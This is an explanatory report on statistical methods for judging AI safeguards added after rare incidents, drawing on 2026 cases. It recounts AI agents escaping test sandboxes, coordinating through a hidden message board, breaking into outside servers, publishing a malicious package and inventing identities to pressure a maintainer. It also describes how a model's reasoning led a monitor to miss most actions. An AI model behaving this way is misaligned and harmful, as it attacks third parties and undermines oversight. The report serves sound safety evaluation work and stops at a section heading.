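# Judging whether an AI safeguard added after an incident worked, when incidents are rare

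## Why a quiet spell after a fix can mislead

When an AI system fails conspicuously, its operator usually adds a safeguard, meaning any control intended to prevent or stop another incident, such as a rule, a filter, a monitor, a sealed test environment, an approval step or a change in training. A quiet spell afterwards is often weak evidence that the safeguard worked, though people tend to credit the safeguard for it. Serious incidents are rare, so some time will usually pass before the next one whether or not anything has changed. Judging the safeguard requires an estimate of how many incidents would have occurred without it, which nobody can observe. Road safety engineers, who rebuild junctions after bad years, and reliability engineers, who maintain shutdown systems that may not be needed for decades, faced this problem long before AI developers did, and much of the relevant statistics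 comes from them.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hard exercises in which an AI agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) must break into software and retrieve a hidden string. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found flaws in the service that supplied the sandboxes with software packages, and used that service to reach the internet and as a message board for one another. They then broke into servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their exercises. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

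The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its old test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic found, which occurred across six of 141,006 runs. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the last, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

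The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

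OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI responded with similar controls. OpenAI moved risky work into more isolated sandboxes and put more barriers between them and the internet. It also extended its monitoring of chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, to all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tools and its more capable models. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an agent's action before it runs if the agent appears to be probing or escaping its environment, or has unexpectedly reached the internet. Anthropic also asked outside testers to seal their sandboxes by default, let the model try to escape under supervision before the real test, check that each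 task has a solution, and watch runs live. AISI promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how it designs its tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had made the changes by 1 October and could resume most of its testing.

These are sensible measures. How would anyone know that they worked?

### What would have happened anyway

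OpenAI had already applied one fix that July, and what followed shows that a short quiet spell can be weak evidence that a fix worked. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the package service. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked a known route to administrator access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. Testing then resumed, and by 8 July agents had found a new way to the internet and had a new board, but the alert that led OpenAI to them did not come until 19 July. Anyone counting known escapes during those eleven days would probably have counted none and concluded that the fix had worked. There had also been earlier warnings. An internal team had seen message-board activity in late May, and a monitoring tool had alerted the company on 27 June, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before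 Hugging Face breach* (2026). But the leaders of the July response did not know about the board or understand what the agents' messages meant.

Even if every incident is detected, a count of incidents means little without the exposure, which is the number of runs, conversations or hours in which an incident could have happened. Exposure dropped sharply after the incidents. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and AISI paused its riskiest tests. A month without incidents while the tests are paused gives no information about the new controls. The relevant measure is the incident rate, which is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure. The number that actually occur also depends on chance, just as ten throws of a die can produce no sixes or several,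 even though each throw has a one-in-six chance of a six.

Judging whether a safeguard worked requires comparing the observed record with the counterfactual, what would have happened over the same period without the safeguard. A before-and-after comparison uses the earlier period as a substitute, which works only if nothing else changed. But AI changes a great deal within months. Of the three models in Anthropic's incidents, only the newest stopped when it recognised a real target. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three isolated cases, but if newer models are more careful, incidents would have become rarer even with the old sandboxes. If newer models are mainly better at breaking out, a safeguard might help a good deal even though the number of incidents stayed the same. Each body also added several controls at once, so even if safety improved because of them, a before-and-after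 comparison could not show which control was responsible.

Chance moves the count as well. Where an incident can happen on many separate occasions, each with a small probability, the number in a given period approximately follows the Poisson distribution. It requires a single input, the expected number *m*. The probability of exactly *k* incidents is then

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (for k = 0 it equals 1). The probability of no incident at all is simply e^(−m). Take Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs as if they gave the true rate. Another 20,000 runs, with nothing repaired, would bring 0.43 incidents on average, and the chance of none would be e^(−0.43), or 65%. A laboratory that did nothing would have about two chances in three of a clean record.

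The Poisson formula assumes that one incident does not make another more likely, which is doubtful here. Four of Anthropic's six runs hit the same company, and OpenAI's agents passed their discoveries to one another. When incidents cluster like this, periods with no incidents and periods with many are both more common than the formula predicts for the same average.

### A useless safeguard that cuts incidents by 77%

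Chance is more misleading when people use incident records to choose which systems to fix. Suppose a company has 1,000 identical deployments of an AI system, each averaging 0.5 incidents a quarter. In the first quarter, some will have more incidents than others by chance, with counts that roughly follow a Poisson distribution. If the company groups the deployments by those counts, every group should average about 0.5 incidents in the second quarter, because all the deployments have the same underlying rate.

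| Incidents in first quarter | Deployments | Average, first quarter | Average, second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 607 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One | 303 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two or more | 90 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the company, alarmed by the worst 90 deployments, gives them a safeguard that has no effect. Their average still falls by 77%, from 2.2 incidents per deployment in the first quarter to 0.5 in the second, and about 55 of the 90 have no incidents at all in the second quarter. The group's total drops from roughly 197 incidents to 45, so a manager could report in good faith that the safeguard prevented about 150 incidents. Meanwhile, the 607 deployments that had no incidents in the first quarter, and got no safeguard, get worse, which will look like further proof that the safeguard works.

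A system chosen for an unusually bad record tends to do better next time even if nothing changes, an effect called regression to the mean. A record reflects both the underlying incident rate and luck. Systems with the worst records tend to have had bad luck, which does not carry over to the next quarter. The effect is larger for rarer incidents. If 1,000 deployments each averaged 0.05 incidents a quarter, about 49 would have an incident in the first quarter, nearly always just one, and 95% of those would have none in the second quarter even without a fix.

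Real deployments differ, and some have bad records because they are more dangerous. A later section derives the empirical Bayes estimate, the standard way to account for both these differences and chance. It is a weighted average of a system's own record and the records of similar systems. The simple example shows that incidents can fall sharply even when the safeguard had no effect.

This error is especially likely with safeguards because organisations install them after a salient failure, and people then judge the result against a "before" figure based on that same failure. The problem applies to severity as well as frequency. The incident that forces a company to act is likely to be among its worst, so the next one will probably be milder whatever the company does.

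A quiet spell is less likely to mislead when the measure before it was adopted for some reason other than a recent incident. In April 2026, before its tests came under scrutiny, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks on which a model trains for reward) for about a month, partly because new ones were arriving faster than it could vet them. It flagged more than 10% of those in use as faulty and reinstated them only once they were fixed. Anthropic suspects that this work may have prevented more severe incidents, and it has some evidence beyond a quiet record. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while the publicly available models Anthropic tested the same way did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment makes it credible that faulty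 environments contribute to severe misbehavior, but it cannot be used to estimate how many incidents the clean-up prevented, because it concentrated the faulty environments in one training run.

Some improvements after a fix are due to the fix rather than luck. In Anthropic's test, the open connection and the fictional company that shared its name with a real one were persistent faults, and four separate runs had already reached the same victim. More runs would probably have done the same had the test continued unchanged. Engineers can verify directly that a path like that is closed, and regression to the mean has little to do with whether the repair succeeds. But agents may still find another path, as OpenAI's did within days of the first repair.

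### The safeguard that never acts

The opposite error is to dismiss a safeguard because it seems never to have done anything. If a classifier like Anthropic's goes a year without blocking an escape, somebody will reasonably ask what it is for, because monitoring costs money every day. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. The company's accounts would show that expense but not any incidents that the monitoring prevented.

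A good safeguard against a rare event can be expected to go long periods without acting. If it should have to act an average of 0.05 times a quarter, or once every five years, even a perfect safeguard has an 82% chance of not acting for a year and a 37% chance of not acting for five. Whether it is worth having then depends on how much harm that one event would do if nothing stopped it.

A broken safeguard can also produce a log with no entries. The classifier may have missed the demands that came, or another control may always act before it. In training, the model may also learn to behave badly in ways the monitor does not catch. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it. Engineers cannot tell these cases from a year without demands by looking at an empty log, so they plant artificial demands, a method covered in its own section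 below.

People credit or scrap a safeguard too quickly because they don't know how many incidents to expect without it. Lacking that estimate, two managers may look at the same quiet year, and one may praise the new monitor while the other proposes switching it off.

### What an evaluator has to ask

The developers have begun to collect evidence without waiting for another incident. OpenAI ran its current monitor over the records of the July incident and found that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That result is useful, but OpenAI had improved the monitor with that incident in mind, so the test overstates how well it would catch an unfamiliar failure. *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that in October the company had its strongest models attack its new containment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier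 AI training* calls for structured safety documentation, ideally a full evidence-based argument about risk, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

Anyone making such an argument about a safeguard added after an incident has to answer the following questions in order, because a mistake in an early answer makes the later ones unreliable.

1. What exactly counts as an incident, how thoroughly has anyone looked for it, and how much exposure was there before and after the change?
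2. If the count since the change is zero, which incident rates does that rule out?
3. How much improvement should one have expected anyway, given that a bad record prompted the change?
4. What happened over the same period to similar systems that did not get the safeguard?
5. When the model runs again from the situation that led to the incident, how often does the failure recur with the safeguard and without it?
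6. Do more frequent events, such as near misses or failures in simulated use, point the same way?
7. If the safeguard has never acted, does it respond to a demand that someone plants on purpose?
8. Given the remaining uncertainty, the cost of the safeguard and the harm it guards against, should the organisation keep it, change it or remove it?

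## Defining the incident and counting the exposure

An evaluator comparing incident rates before and after a safeguard should settle five things in writing before looking at the results: which events are incidents, how severe an event must be to count, what unit measures exposure, when the "after" period begins, and how people search for incidents in both periods. A small change in any of these can shift the comparison as much as a good safeguard would.

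### What counts as one incident

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares published definitions of an AI incident and finds that they differ on whether harm has to occur. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of press and volunteer reports, includes events in which an AI system nearly caused harm. The European Union's AI Act counts an event as a "serious incident" only if harm occurred. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, mostly requires harm but also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The AISI agent's failed attempt to plant malicious code fits the database's definition, but it would not be a serious incident under the AI Act unless it led to one of the harms the Act lists.

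Those legal definitions determine what a company must report, but an evaluator needs a definition that fits what the safeguard is meant to prevent. For a sealed test environment, the evaluator could reasonably count an incident whenever an agent acts on a computer outside the test without the owner's permission, even if no one is harmed.

The definition should also leave out the cause, since opinions about causes change. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September, after rerunning the models from points in the transcripts and examining their internal activity, it also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. Someone counting "misaligned actions" might have recorded none in July and several in September for the same events.

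The severity threshold needs equal care. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists further cases, which the company considers significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. In some, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. The server cases count if the threshold is running commands on someone else's machine, but the form submission counts only if the threshold is lowered to any unintended action on a real website. After a serious incident, an operator may well start recording milder cases that it would previously have ignored.

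A threshold that people can check against a log, such as whether the agent read or changed data on an outsider's computer, is preferable to a word like "serious", which reviewers may interpret differently. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the severity of 10 incidents across ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, even though the scale gives partial credit for close ratings. The figure is rough because it comes from only two reviewers and 10 incidents.

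The count also depends on how the evaluator treats repeated events. AISI declared one incident, which comprised 10 runs and 19 unauthorised actions, so its count is 1, 10 or 19 depending on the unit. Any of these units can work if the evaluator uses it throughout, but the larger counts contain less information than they seem to, because the events within an incident are not independent. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated. Counting each agent separately would count one shared discovery many times.

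*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gives a whole campaign one record, however many artefacts it leaves behind. Similarly, counting one incident per underlying fault, with the number of runs noted beside it, works well for estimating a rate. This rule suits rare, distinct events but works badly for harm that accumulates. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the chatbot Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour. Each image might fall below a severity threshold that the whole stream far exceeds. To judge a safeguard against that kind of harm, one would measure images per hour instead of counting incidents.

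### When "after" begins

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, found three incidents the next day and published them on 30 July. According to Anthropic, outside testing had resumed under the new practices by 31 August, but some high-risk training environments were still on hold and others were waiting for an updated classifier. The safeguards therefore had no single start date. An evaluator who counts exposure from 30 July would credit the new classifier with weeks in which it had little to block. Evaluators should count exposure separately for each kind of work, starting once the safeguard is running there and the work has resumed.

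Each incident belongs to the period in which it happened, regardless of when it was discovered. For example, Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026 but came to light in August. Sorting it by discovery date makes it look like a failure of the July response, when it actually raises the "before" count from three to four.

Late discovery also makes incidents in the most recent months look rarer than they were. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found a mean delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. A few very late reports can raise a mean, but if delays are often close to that long, a review three months after a fix will miss incidents that have already happened. One remedy is to allow the same time for discovering incidents from before and after the fix, for example by counting only those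 found within 90 days of happening.

### Which runs belong in the denominator

The cybersecurity testing that Anthropic reviewed in July had three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one per 47,000. That is the wrong rate for judging the repair, because all the incidents, including the fourth, arose in misconfigured evaluations that one partner, Irregular, had built. Runs in environments without that fault had little chance of producing the same incident, so including them dilutes the rate.

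Suppose, for illustration, that 3,000 of the 141,006 runs used the faulty environments, and that nothing is repaired before the next 20,000 runs. The rate in the faulty environments would be one incident per 1,000 runs. The overall rate gives 0.43 expected incidents in the next 20,000 runs, however many of them use the faulty environments. That figure is right if the proportion stays the same, because about 425 runs are then at risk. If the laboratory drops the partner, it should expect none of these incidents, with or without a new monitor. If it uses the partner more and 3,000 of the runs are at risk, it should expect three.

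AISI's tests show how much the definition of an incident and the count of exposure can change a rate. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs with the internet deliberately left open, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, about 5,000 times Anthropic's rate of 0.004%, or six runs in 141,006. Some of the gap comes from AISI's lower threshold, since it counted unauthorised actions and Anthropic counted break-ins. But AISI's figure also covers one model attempting one exercise with an open connection, while Anthropic's covers many exercises, including runs with far less opportunity to go wrong. The model matters too, since only one of AISI's 79 runs with other models went wrong, or about 1%. A laboratory that switched models between the periods before and after a safeguard could see a fall that large even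 if the safeguard had no effect.

The right denominator depends on what the safeguard is for. The repair of the open connection would be judged against the number of runs in that partner's environments. For Anthropic's new classifier, the denominator is the much larger number of all internal evaluation runs, because any of them could produce an escape attempt.

Narrowing the denominator after seeing where the incidents fell is risky, because one can always find some small group of runs with an alarming rate. The criteria should be facts that someone could have established before the run began, such as which partner built the environment, which model ran, whether the connection was open, and whether the task had a solution. Whether the task had a solution is a reasonable candidate here. Anthropic notes that agents facing an offline target or an impossible task often look for another way to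 finish, and in several of the incident runs Claude had failed to reach its intended target.

It is worse to use a denominator that the safeguard itself changes. Suppose that in 1,000 runs, agents reach the internet 100 times and cause five incidents. After engineers seal the sandboxes, agents in another 1,000 runs reach it 10 times and cause one incident. Incidents per run have fallen by 80%, but incidents per run *that reached the internet* have doubled, from 5% to 10%, because the seal mainly stopped agents that were less persistent and less likely to cause incidents. An evaluator using the second measure would report that the seal had made things worse.

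Runs also differ in length. Anthropic's incident runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If incidents occur once per 10,000 hours, two-hour runs will average one incident per 5,000 runs, and 20-hour runs one per 500. As an operator's agents take on longer tasks, its incident rate per run could rise tenfold while its rate per hour stays flat. Hours are also an imperfect measure, because the risk may change during a run. If agents stray mainly after exhausting the intended routes, the tenth hour is riskier than the first. Recording both runs and hours takes almost no extra effort.

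### What Anthropic's searches could find

Anthropic wanted to disclose its incidents quickly, so in July it used an AI agent to search the records. The search did not cover a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling material for METR's independent review. It contained the January incident, so the July count of three was too low.

The company then searched a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts from its red team, evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and the logs of subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task). It first flagged the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no other case of similar or worse severity.

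This is fairly good evidence that no large group of similar break-ins remains in the records, and better evidence than the July search provided, because the scan reached well beyond the places where people expected trouble. However, the other 472 million transcripts went through only the first filter, which would have missed an incident that didn't leave the sign it looked for. Finding all four known incidents is a useful check on the search, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. The people who designed the scan also knew what those four looked like. The milder incidents that Anthropic published in October do not contradict the finding, which concerns only cases at least as severe as the four.

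The 481 million transcripts are the wrong denominator for the incident rate because they include helpers' logs and entirely different kinds of work. Dividing the four incidents by that total gives one per 120 million transcripts, which is low but meaningless. Searching more widely makes the incident count more complete, but it does not add occasions when the incident could have happened.

### When better monitoring raises the count

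Operators tend to improve their monitoring when they add a safeguard. Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added the classifier and extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. The two victim organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected the intrusions.

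The number of incidents that an operator should expect to record is

incident rate × exposure × probability of detecting an incident

and a change in any of the three will change it. Suppose a safeguard halves the true rate while new monitoring quadruples the chance of detection.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Incidents that occur | 10 | 5 |
| Share detected | 20% | 80% |
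| Incidents recorded | 2 | 4 |

The record shows incidents doubling. A manager who trusted it would scrap a safeguard that had prevented half of them.

The detection rate can also fall. When Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors on the transcript in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. The model's written reasoning contained firm claims that the environment was simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. The count of detected incidents could therefore fall because a later model's reasoning is more convincing, even if its behaviour has not improved.

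The best remedy is to run the new search over the old records, as Anthropic did, and use its results to count the incidents in both periods. This works only if the operator kept equally detailed records for both. Otherwise, the evaluator can run the old search on both periods and exclude incidents that only the new monitor found. It also helps to mix old and new transcripts and hide the dates from whoever judges the doubtful cases.

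Some incidents come to light in ways that automated searches do not cover. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Such reports depend on how attentive people are, and people are more attentive after a public scandal.

Other organisations also searched their past records after July. AISI had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, when iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* covered the incident. METR (2026) announced in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. To calculate a rate from a finding like METR's, one needs to know how many runs the scan covered and what proportion of real incidents it would have caught.

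### Estimating what two searches missed

A second search can help estimate that proportion. Biologists estimate the size of a fish population by marking a catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. The same method, capture-recapture, works for incidents.

Suppose one team reads transcripts and finds 12 incidents. Another team, working separately from network logs, finds 10, of which six are also on the first team's list. The network team caught six of the 12 incidents that the transcript team had found, so it seems to detect about half. If it detects half of all incidents, its 10 finds imply about 20 in total. Between them the teams saw 16 (12 + 10 − 6), which leaves about four that both missed. In general, if the searches find *n*₁ and *n*₂ incidents with *m* in common, the estimated total is

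*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

The estimate is unstable with numbers this small. An overlap of four would have given an estimated total of 30, and an overlap of eight would have given 15.

The calculation assumes that both teams search the same set of runs and that an incident one team finds is no easier than any other for the second team to find. Real searches usually break the second assumption, because conspicuous incidents are easier for both teams to find. Suppose there are 30 incidents, 20 conspicuous and 10 that neither team can detect. If the transcript team finds 60% of the conspicuous ones and the network team independently finds 50%, they will on average find 12 and 10, with six in common. The estimate is again 20, which is the number of incidents the teams were able to find, not the total of 30. Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low. The estimate is too high when the teams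 look in different places, because they then find too few incidents in common.

Anthropic's counts cannot support an estimate of this kind. The July search found three incidents, and the later, wide scan found the same three and one more, so the formula gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, with none missed. But the formula always implies that none were missed when the later search finds everything the earlier one did. The July search also never covered the transcripts that held the fourth incident, the later scan's designers knew about all four, and both searches relied on AI to read the records. A team working only from network logs, without the transcripts or the earlier results, would be more independent, and it could not be misled by a model's reasoning into dismissing a finding.

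Public sources raise the same difficulty. Kumar and colleagues gathered 602 candidate records from 17 channels and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487. They warn against using the duplicates to estimate how many incidents nobody reported, because the channels overlap and are not random samples.

### Why public databases rarely supply rates

An operator with few incidents of its own usually can't get an incident rate from a public database, because these databases record what people chose to report and almost never how often the systems ran without trouble.

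Self-driving cars are a rare case in which researchers can check a public database against an official record. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report collisions within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues sorted months into phases, from no known incidents to rapid expansion, first using the AI Incident Database and then using California's reports. The two versions agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a Cohen's kappa of (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The database had no incidents in 46 of the months, although the cars continued to have collisions.

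The paper counts 85 months in a span that holds 74, and it gives the lowest monthly number of collisions as zero in one place and at least one in another, so the second decimal of kappa is not very reliable. Some of the disagreement also comes from differing definitions. California counts collisions that no newspaper would cover, while the database includes crashes in other states and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. Even so, for judging a safety measure in California, the database would have been close to noise.

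Mileage figures let researchers check whether a change in the number of incidents reflects a change in use, which is impossible for most AI systems. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to decline. Abraham and colleagues take this to mean that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, kept the count up. The decline is too uncertain to show that, since a trend of that size would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time (p = 0.274). Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles driven, so the same researchers estimated exposure from the number of developers who had bookmarked eight popular tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is at best a rough guide to how much people used them.

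Even the share of incidents that do harm can mislead. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 87 of the 92 failures that occurred without an attacker caused real harm, compared with two of the 199 vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed responsibly. If researchers disclose more vulnerabilities next year, the harmful share will fall, even if the agents in use are no safer. Kumar and colleagues therefore rule out using the registry to estimate failure rates or to judge whether a control works. The registry can help an operator decide which kinds of incident to define and look for, but the operator has to count exposure from its own logs.

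## What zero incidents can and cannot show

An operator that has defined its incidents and counted its exposure will often find that it has had no incidents since adding the safeguard. This rules out only incident rates high enough that an incident would probably have happened by now. The greater the exposure, the lower the rates that can be ruled out.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every run has the same small probability *p* of causing an incident, and that the runs are independent. One run is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that *n* runs are all clean is

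(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

The next step is to find the rate at which so good a record would turn up only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np = 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no incidents, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Any higher rate would have produced at least one incident more than 95% of the time. This shortcut for the 95% upper confidence bound is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations. After 300 operations without a certain complication, its true rate could still be 1%.

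If the old rate is Anthropic's six bad runs in 141,006, or one in 23,500, the bound 3/n falls below it after about 70,000 clean runs. Showing that the rate has fallen by 90% requires a bound below one in 235,000, which takes about 700,000 clean runs, five times the number of runs Anthropic searched in July. Even these figures are too low, because they assume the old rate is known exactly, when it is estimated from only six bad runs.

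In general, a clean record places the new rate below the old one once there has been enough exposure to expect three incidents at the old rate. The choice of denominator therefore affects how long an operator must wait. If the three incidents behind those six runs all came from 3,000 runs in faulty environments, as in the earlier illustration, 3,000 clean runs in the repaired environments would be enough, and clean runs elsewhere would not count toward that total.

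The bound is easy to misuse because it looks like an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers who use the rule of three to compare interventions may mix methods and reach incoherent assessments. Suppose a new sandbox has had 1,000 clean runs. That is too few to show much about it either way, and its upper bound is one in 333. A manager who compares that bound with the old sandbox's observed rate of one in 23,500 will conclude that the new one may be 70 times worse, and may go back to the sandbox that leaked.

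### Comparing two counts

Allowing for uncertainty in the old rate requires comparing the two counts directly. Suppose exposure is equal before and after the safeguard. If the safeguard does nothing, each incident is equally likely to fall in either period, so the probability that six incidents would all fall in the earlier one is (1/2)^6, or 1/64. For three incidents it is 1/8. By the usual 5% standard, zero incidents after the safeguard is evidence of an improvement only if there were at least five before it (1/32), so six is enough and three is not.

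When the two periods differ in exposure, the before period's share of total exposure replaces the one-half. If 20,000 clean runs follow the 141,006 earlier runs, that share is 88%, and even if the safeguard had no effect, all six incidents would fall in the before period 45% of the time. Lowering that probability to the 5% standard would take about 91,000 clean runs, compared with 70,000 when the old rate is treated as known.

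All of this assumes six separate incidents, but Anthropic had three, because four of the six runs reached the same company through the same faulty test. Counting those runs separately treats one fault as four independent events. With three incidents, and treating the old rate as known, the evaluator needs about 141,000 runs without an incident to show that the new rate is lower, and 1.4 million to show a 90% cut. If the old rate is not treated as known, showing that the new rate is lower takes about 242,000.

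Clean runs can share a cause too. O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* notes that the rule of three requires independent events with a constant probability. Suppose an operator has 70,000 clean runs, 1,000 in each of 70 environments. If the danger lies in how an environment is configured, the operator has tested only 70 configurations. The bound is then 3/70, so up to about 4% of environments could still contain a fault of this kind.

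The same clean test record can also support very different claims about later use, depending on whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where evaluators start an agent at each step ten times and it fails every time. The paper calculates how many attempts at individual steps the agent could then make in deployment before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps each step it has completed. OpenAI's agents were closer to the second case, because they left credentials and tools for one another on a message board.

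Even those limits assume that the chance of success at each step stays below a fixed cap whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which this assumption fails. If one hidden factor makes every attempt in a campaign succeed, and is present in 1% of campaigns, each step seems to succeed 1% of the time. A two-step task will then succeed once in 100 campaigns, rather than the once in 10,000 calculated by multiplying the rates for each step. A leaked administrator password could be such a factor.

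Neither the rule of three nor the coin-toss comparison accounts for how the case was chosen. In the earlier example of identical deployments, about 61% of those picked for a bad first quarter had no incidents in the second, even though the safeguard did nothing. The coin-toss comparison gives a chance of only 1/8 for three incidents before and none after.

### How far a zero should change an opinion

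A significance test measures how surprising the record would be if the safeguard did nothing. A manager usually wants to know how likely it is that the safeguard works, which also depends on how likely that seemed beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the safeguard works equal the odds before seeing the record multiplied by how many times more probable the record is if the safeguard works than if it does nothing.

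Suppose a safeguard either cuts the incident rate by 90% or does nothing, and both are equally likely at first. Suppose also that, without the safeguard, we would expect two incidents on average over the exposure since it was added. If the safeguard does nothing, the chance of zero incidents is e^(−2), or 14%. If it cuts the rate by 90%, the expected number is 0.2 and the chance of zero incidents is e^(−0.2), or 82%. Zero incidents are about six times as likely if the safeguard cuts the rate by 90%, so seeing none moves the odds from 1:1 to 6:1 and raises the probability that the safeguard works from 50% to 86%.

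If only 0.2 incidents would be expected without the safeguard, the chance of seeing none is 82% if the safeguard does nothing and 98% if it prevents 90% of incidents. Seeing none therefore raises the probability that the safeguard works from 50% to only 55%. A single incident would change that probability much more, because it is ten times as likely if the safeguard does nothing, before allowing for the incident-free time around it.

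| Incidents expected without the safeguard | Probability it works after none | Probability it works after one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 11% |
| 1 | 71% | 20% |
| 2 | 86% | 38% |
| 3 | 94% | 60% |
| 5 | 99% | 90% |

The starting odds that a safeguard works deserve as much thought as the incident count. Physically disconnecting a test network is more likely to work than adding a sentence to a prompt. An evaluator who gave the added sentence a 20% chance of working would raise that to 60% after the same clean record if two incidents had been expected. If only 0.2 had been expected, the estimate would barely move from 20%, and it would rest almost entirely on the evaluator's judgment of the engineering.

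Some analysts try to avoid that judgment with a "noninformative" prior, a set of starting probabilities intended to favour no particular answer. But *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that there are several such priors and they can lead to conflicting conclusions. After 20,000 clean runs, a prior that treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely gives an average estimate of about one incident in 20,000 runs, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about one in 40,000. The paper recommends using all the available information and keeping the whole range of uncertainty. It also warns that using an upper bound in later calculations to be cautious may backfire, as it did for the manager comparing sandboxes.

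Considering only two hypotheses is also a simplification, because many safeguards help a little, and a clean record does little to distinguish a modest benefit from none. If a safeguard is thought equally likely to halve the incident rate or to do nothing, seeing no incidents where two were expected without it raises the probability that it halves the rate from 50% to 73%.

### OpenAI's several quiet weeks

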